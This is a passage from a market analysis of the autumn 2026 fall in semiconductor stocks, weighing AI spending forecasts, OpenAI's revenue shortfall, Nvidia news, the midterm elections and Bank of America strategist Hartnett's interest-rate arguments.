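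The wider bond market was calmer. An index of highly rated technology bonds yielded 6.2%, up from 4.5% a year earlier, but much of that rise reflected higher government yields. In mid-October, the extra yield these bonds paid over government debt had barely moved. The companies that buy most of the chips mainly faced higher interest costs, rather than the credit problems of the weakest borrowers.

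Still, those companies were running short of their own money. Hartnett cited forecasts that the largest cloud companies would spend $807 billion in 2026 and $1.16 trillion in 2027, leaving them with free cash flow of −$63 billion and then −$163 billion. In the spring they could pay for most of their chips out of profits, but with negative free cash flow, further growth in orders depends more on borrowing or selling new shares.

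### OpenAI, Nvidia and an election

Press reports gave several other explanations for the falls, and some fit the timing better than others.

On 8 October, Nvidia fell 2.9%, AMD 3.9% and Intel 5.3% after reports that OpenAI was taking in about $50 billion a year, some $20 billion less than outsiders had expected (郑 (2026), in *OpenAI被曝年化收入不及预期，多只美股半导体股集体下挫*). The SOX fell 6.4% on 4 December, the same day new reports again put OpenAI's annual revenue at about $50 billion, almost 20% below the company's own target.

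The $20 billion shortfall is only about 2.5% of the industry's $807 billion in spending. It could matter more because of the role suppliers play in financing their customers. In October Broadcom was reportedly in early talks over $50 billion of debt to help OpenAI pay for custom chips, and Nvidia was reportedly considering a guarantee for $250 billion of data-centre financing. Neither deal was complete, but a guarantee of that size would be more than twice Nvidia's quarterly revenue, so suppliers' financing of their own customers was potentially much larger than it had been in the spring.

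OpenAI's weakness may also partly reflect a loss of market share. Shares in Anthropic, its main rival, rose more than 4% to a record on 4 December, according to 每日经济新闻. If customers are moving from one AI company to another, the industry still needs chips to serve them.

每日经济新闻 reported in November that Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. One day that week Nvidia closed 4.3% lower while Broadcom and AMD each rose more than 5%, which suggests that investors initially saw the resignation as a problem for Nvidia rather than for the industry. But on 13 November the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index was down 6% during the day and AMD was down 10%, according to 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数日内跌6%* (2026). The index recovered nearly half of its loss by the close. On 4 December Nvidia confirmed that it would file its quarterly report late and disclosed a material weakness in its financial controls,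 and its shares fell almost 8%.

For November as a whole, Nvidia fell 25% and Broadcom less than 1%. Nvidia led the decline after being one of the slower-rising stocks in the index in the spring.

Commentators linked the fall of 5 November to the midterm elections two days earlier. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tech Stocks Give Back Post-Election Gains as Chipmakers Fall* (2026) cites an Agence France-Presse report that investors were weighing whether the new officeholders would restrict the building of data centres. This is plausible, because chip stocks had already fallen 3% on 4 November while the big technology companies rose. But the SOX was up 6.8% on the morning of 6 November, although no planning law had changed overnight. Worry about politics may have started the selling, but it can't explain the size of the moves.

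### What the company results showed

Many commentators doubted AI spending in the autumn, but chip companies' reported results showed little sign of weakness. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia's revenue rose 103% from a year earlier, to $115.8 billion, and it expected about $130 billion in the next quarter. Marvell, which makes networking chips for data centres, grew 52%. EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026) collects these figures and similar ones from the equipment makers.

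Analysts had also raised their spending forecasts. In May, MUFG put 2026 spending by the top five cloud companies at $775 billion. The consensus Hartnett used in October was $807 billion, though the two figures may cover slightly different groups of companies.

By December, chip orders had not yet fallen, and the case for an AI spending slump was based on financing costs and one customer's disappointing revenue. The sellers could still be right, because share prices depend on the next several years and Cisco's shares fell before its orders did.

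The effect of interest rates is harder to judge. Hartnett's slogan is that bonds pop bubbles, yet the SOX rose to 13,218 while ten-year yields were at their highest since 2002. During the slide that followed, the market-implied chance of an October rate rise fell from over 50% to 14%, which should have helped chip stocks if fear of the Federal Reserve was driving them from day to day. On 4 December a weak jobs report again led traders to expect fewer rate rises, and chip stocks fell 6.4%. Higher rates probably hurt chip stocks slowly, by making AI debt more expensive, and they don't explain the worst individual days.

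### The December note

In the note of 3 December, Hartnett and colleagues drew the economy as a wheel. Rate cuts make borrowing cheap, AI spending and share prices rise, and this raises inflation. The Federal Reserve then raises rates, borrowing becomes expensive, AI spending and share prices fall, and inflation comes down. They placed the economy at the point where the Federal Reserve is raising rates, with more expensive borrowing and lower AI spending next.

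Their evidence is the real yield on ten-year government bonds, the yield after expected inflation, which had reached 2.9%. They wrote that real yields of 4% ended the Japanese bubble in 1990 and the dot-com bubble in 2000, and that 3% was enough to end the subprime mortgage bubble in 2008. This evidence has the same weakness as the table of bubble peaks, because it leaves out any times when real yields were that high and no bubble burst.

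They also counted 16 periods of rising American interest rates in the past 70 years, 12 of which came with a recession. Bank of America's economists nonetheless forecast that this one would end without a recession. Hartnett's scenarios for the S&P 500 in 2027 are 6,666 in a recession, 7,777 without one and 8,888 in a wider bubble (EconoTimes' *Hartnett Maps 2027 S&P 500 Scenarios From 6,666 to 8,888* (2026)). He presumably chose these numbers for their repeated digits rather than calculating them. From the close on 4 December, they would mean a loss of 9% and gains of 7% and 22%.

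Hartnett was still advising clients to avoid risk until the Federal Reserve finished raising rates, the danger of a default among AI borrowers faded and inflation fell without a recession. But his plan for 2027, quoted in MacroBusiness' *Hartnett does 2027* (2026), was to wait for interest-rate rises and the dollar to peak in the spring and then buy the assets that do well in a recovery, with chips first on the list.
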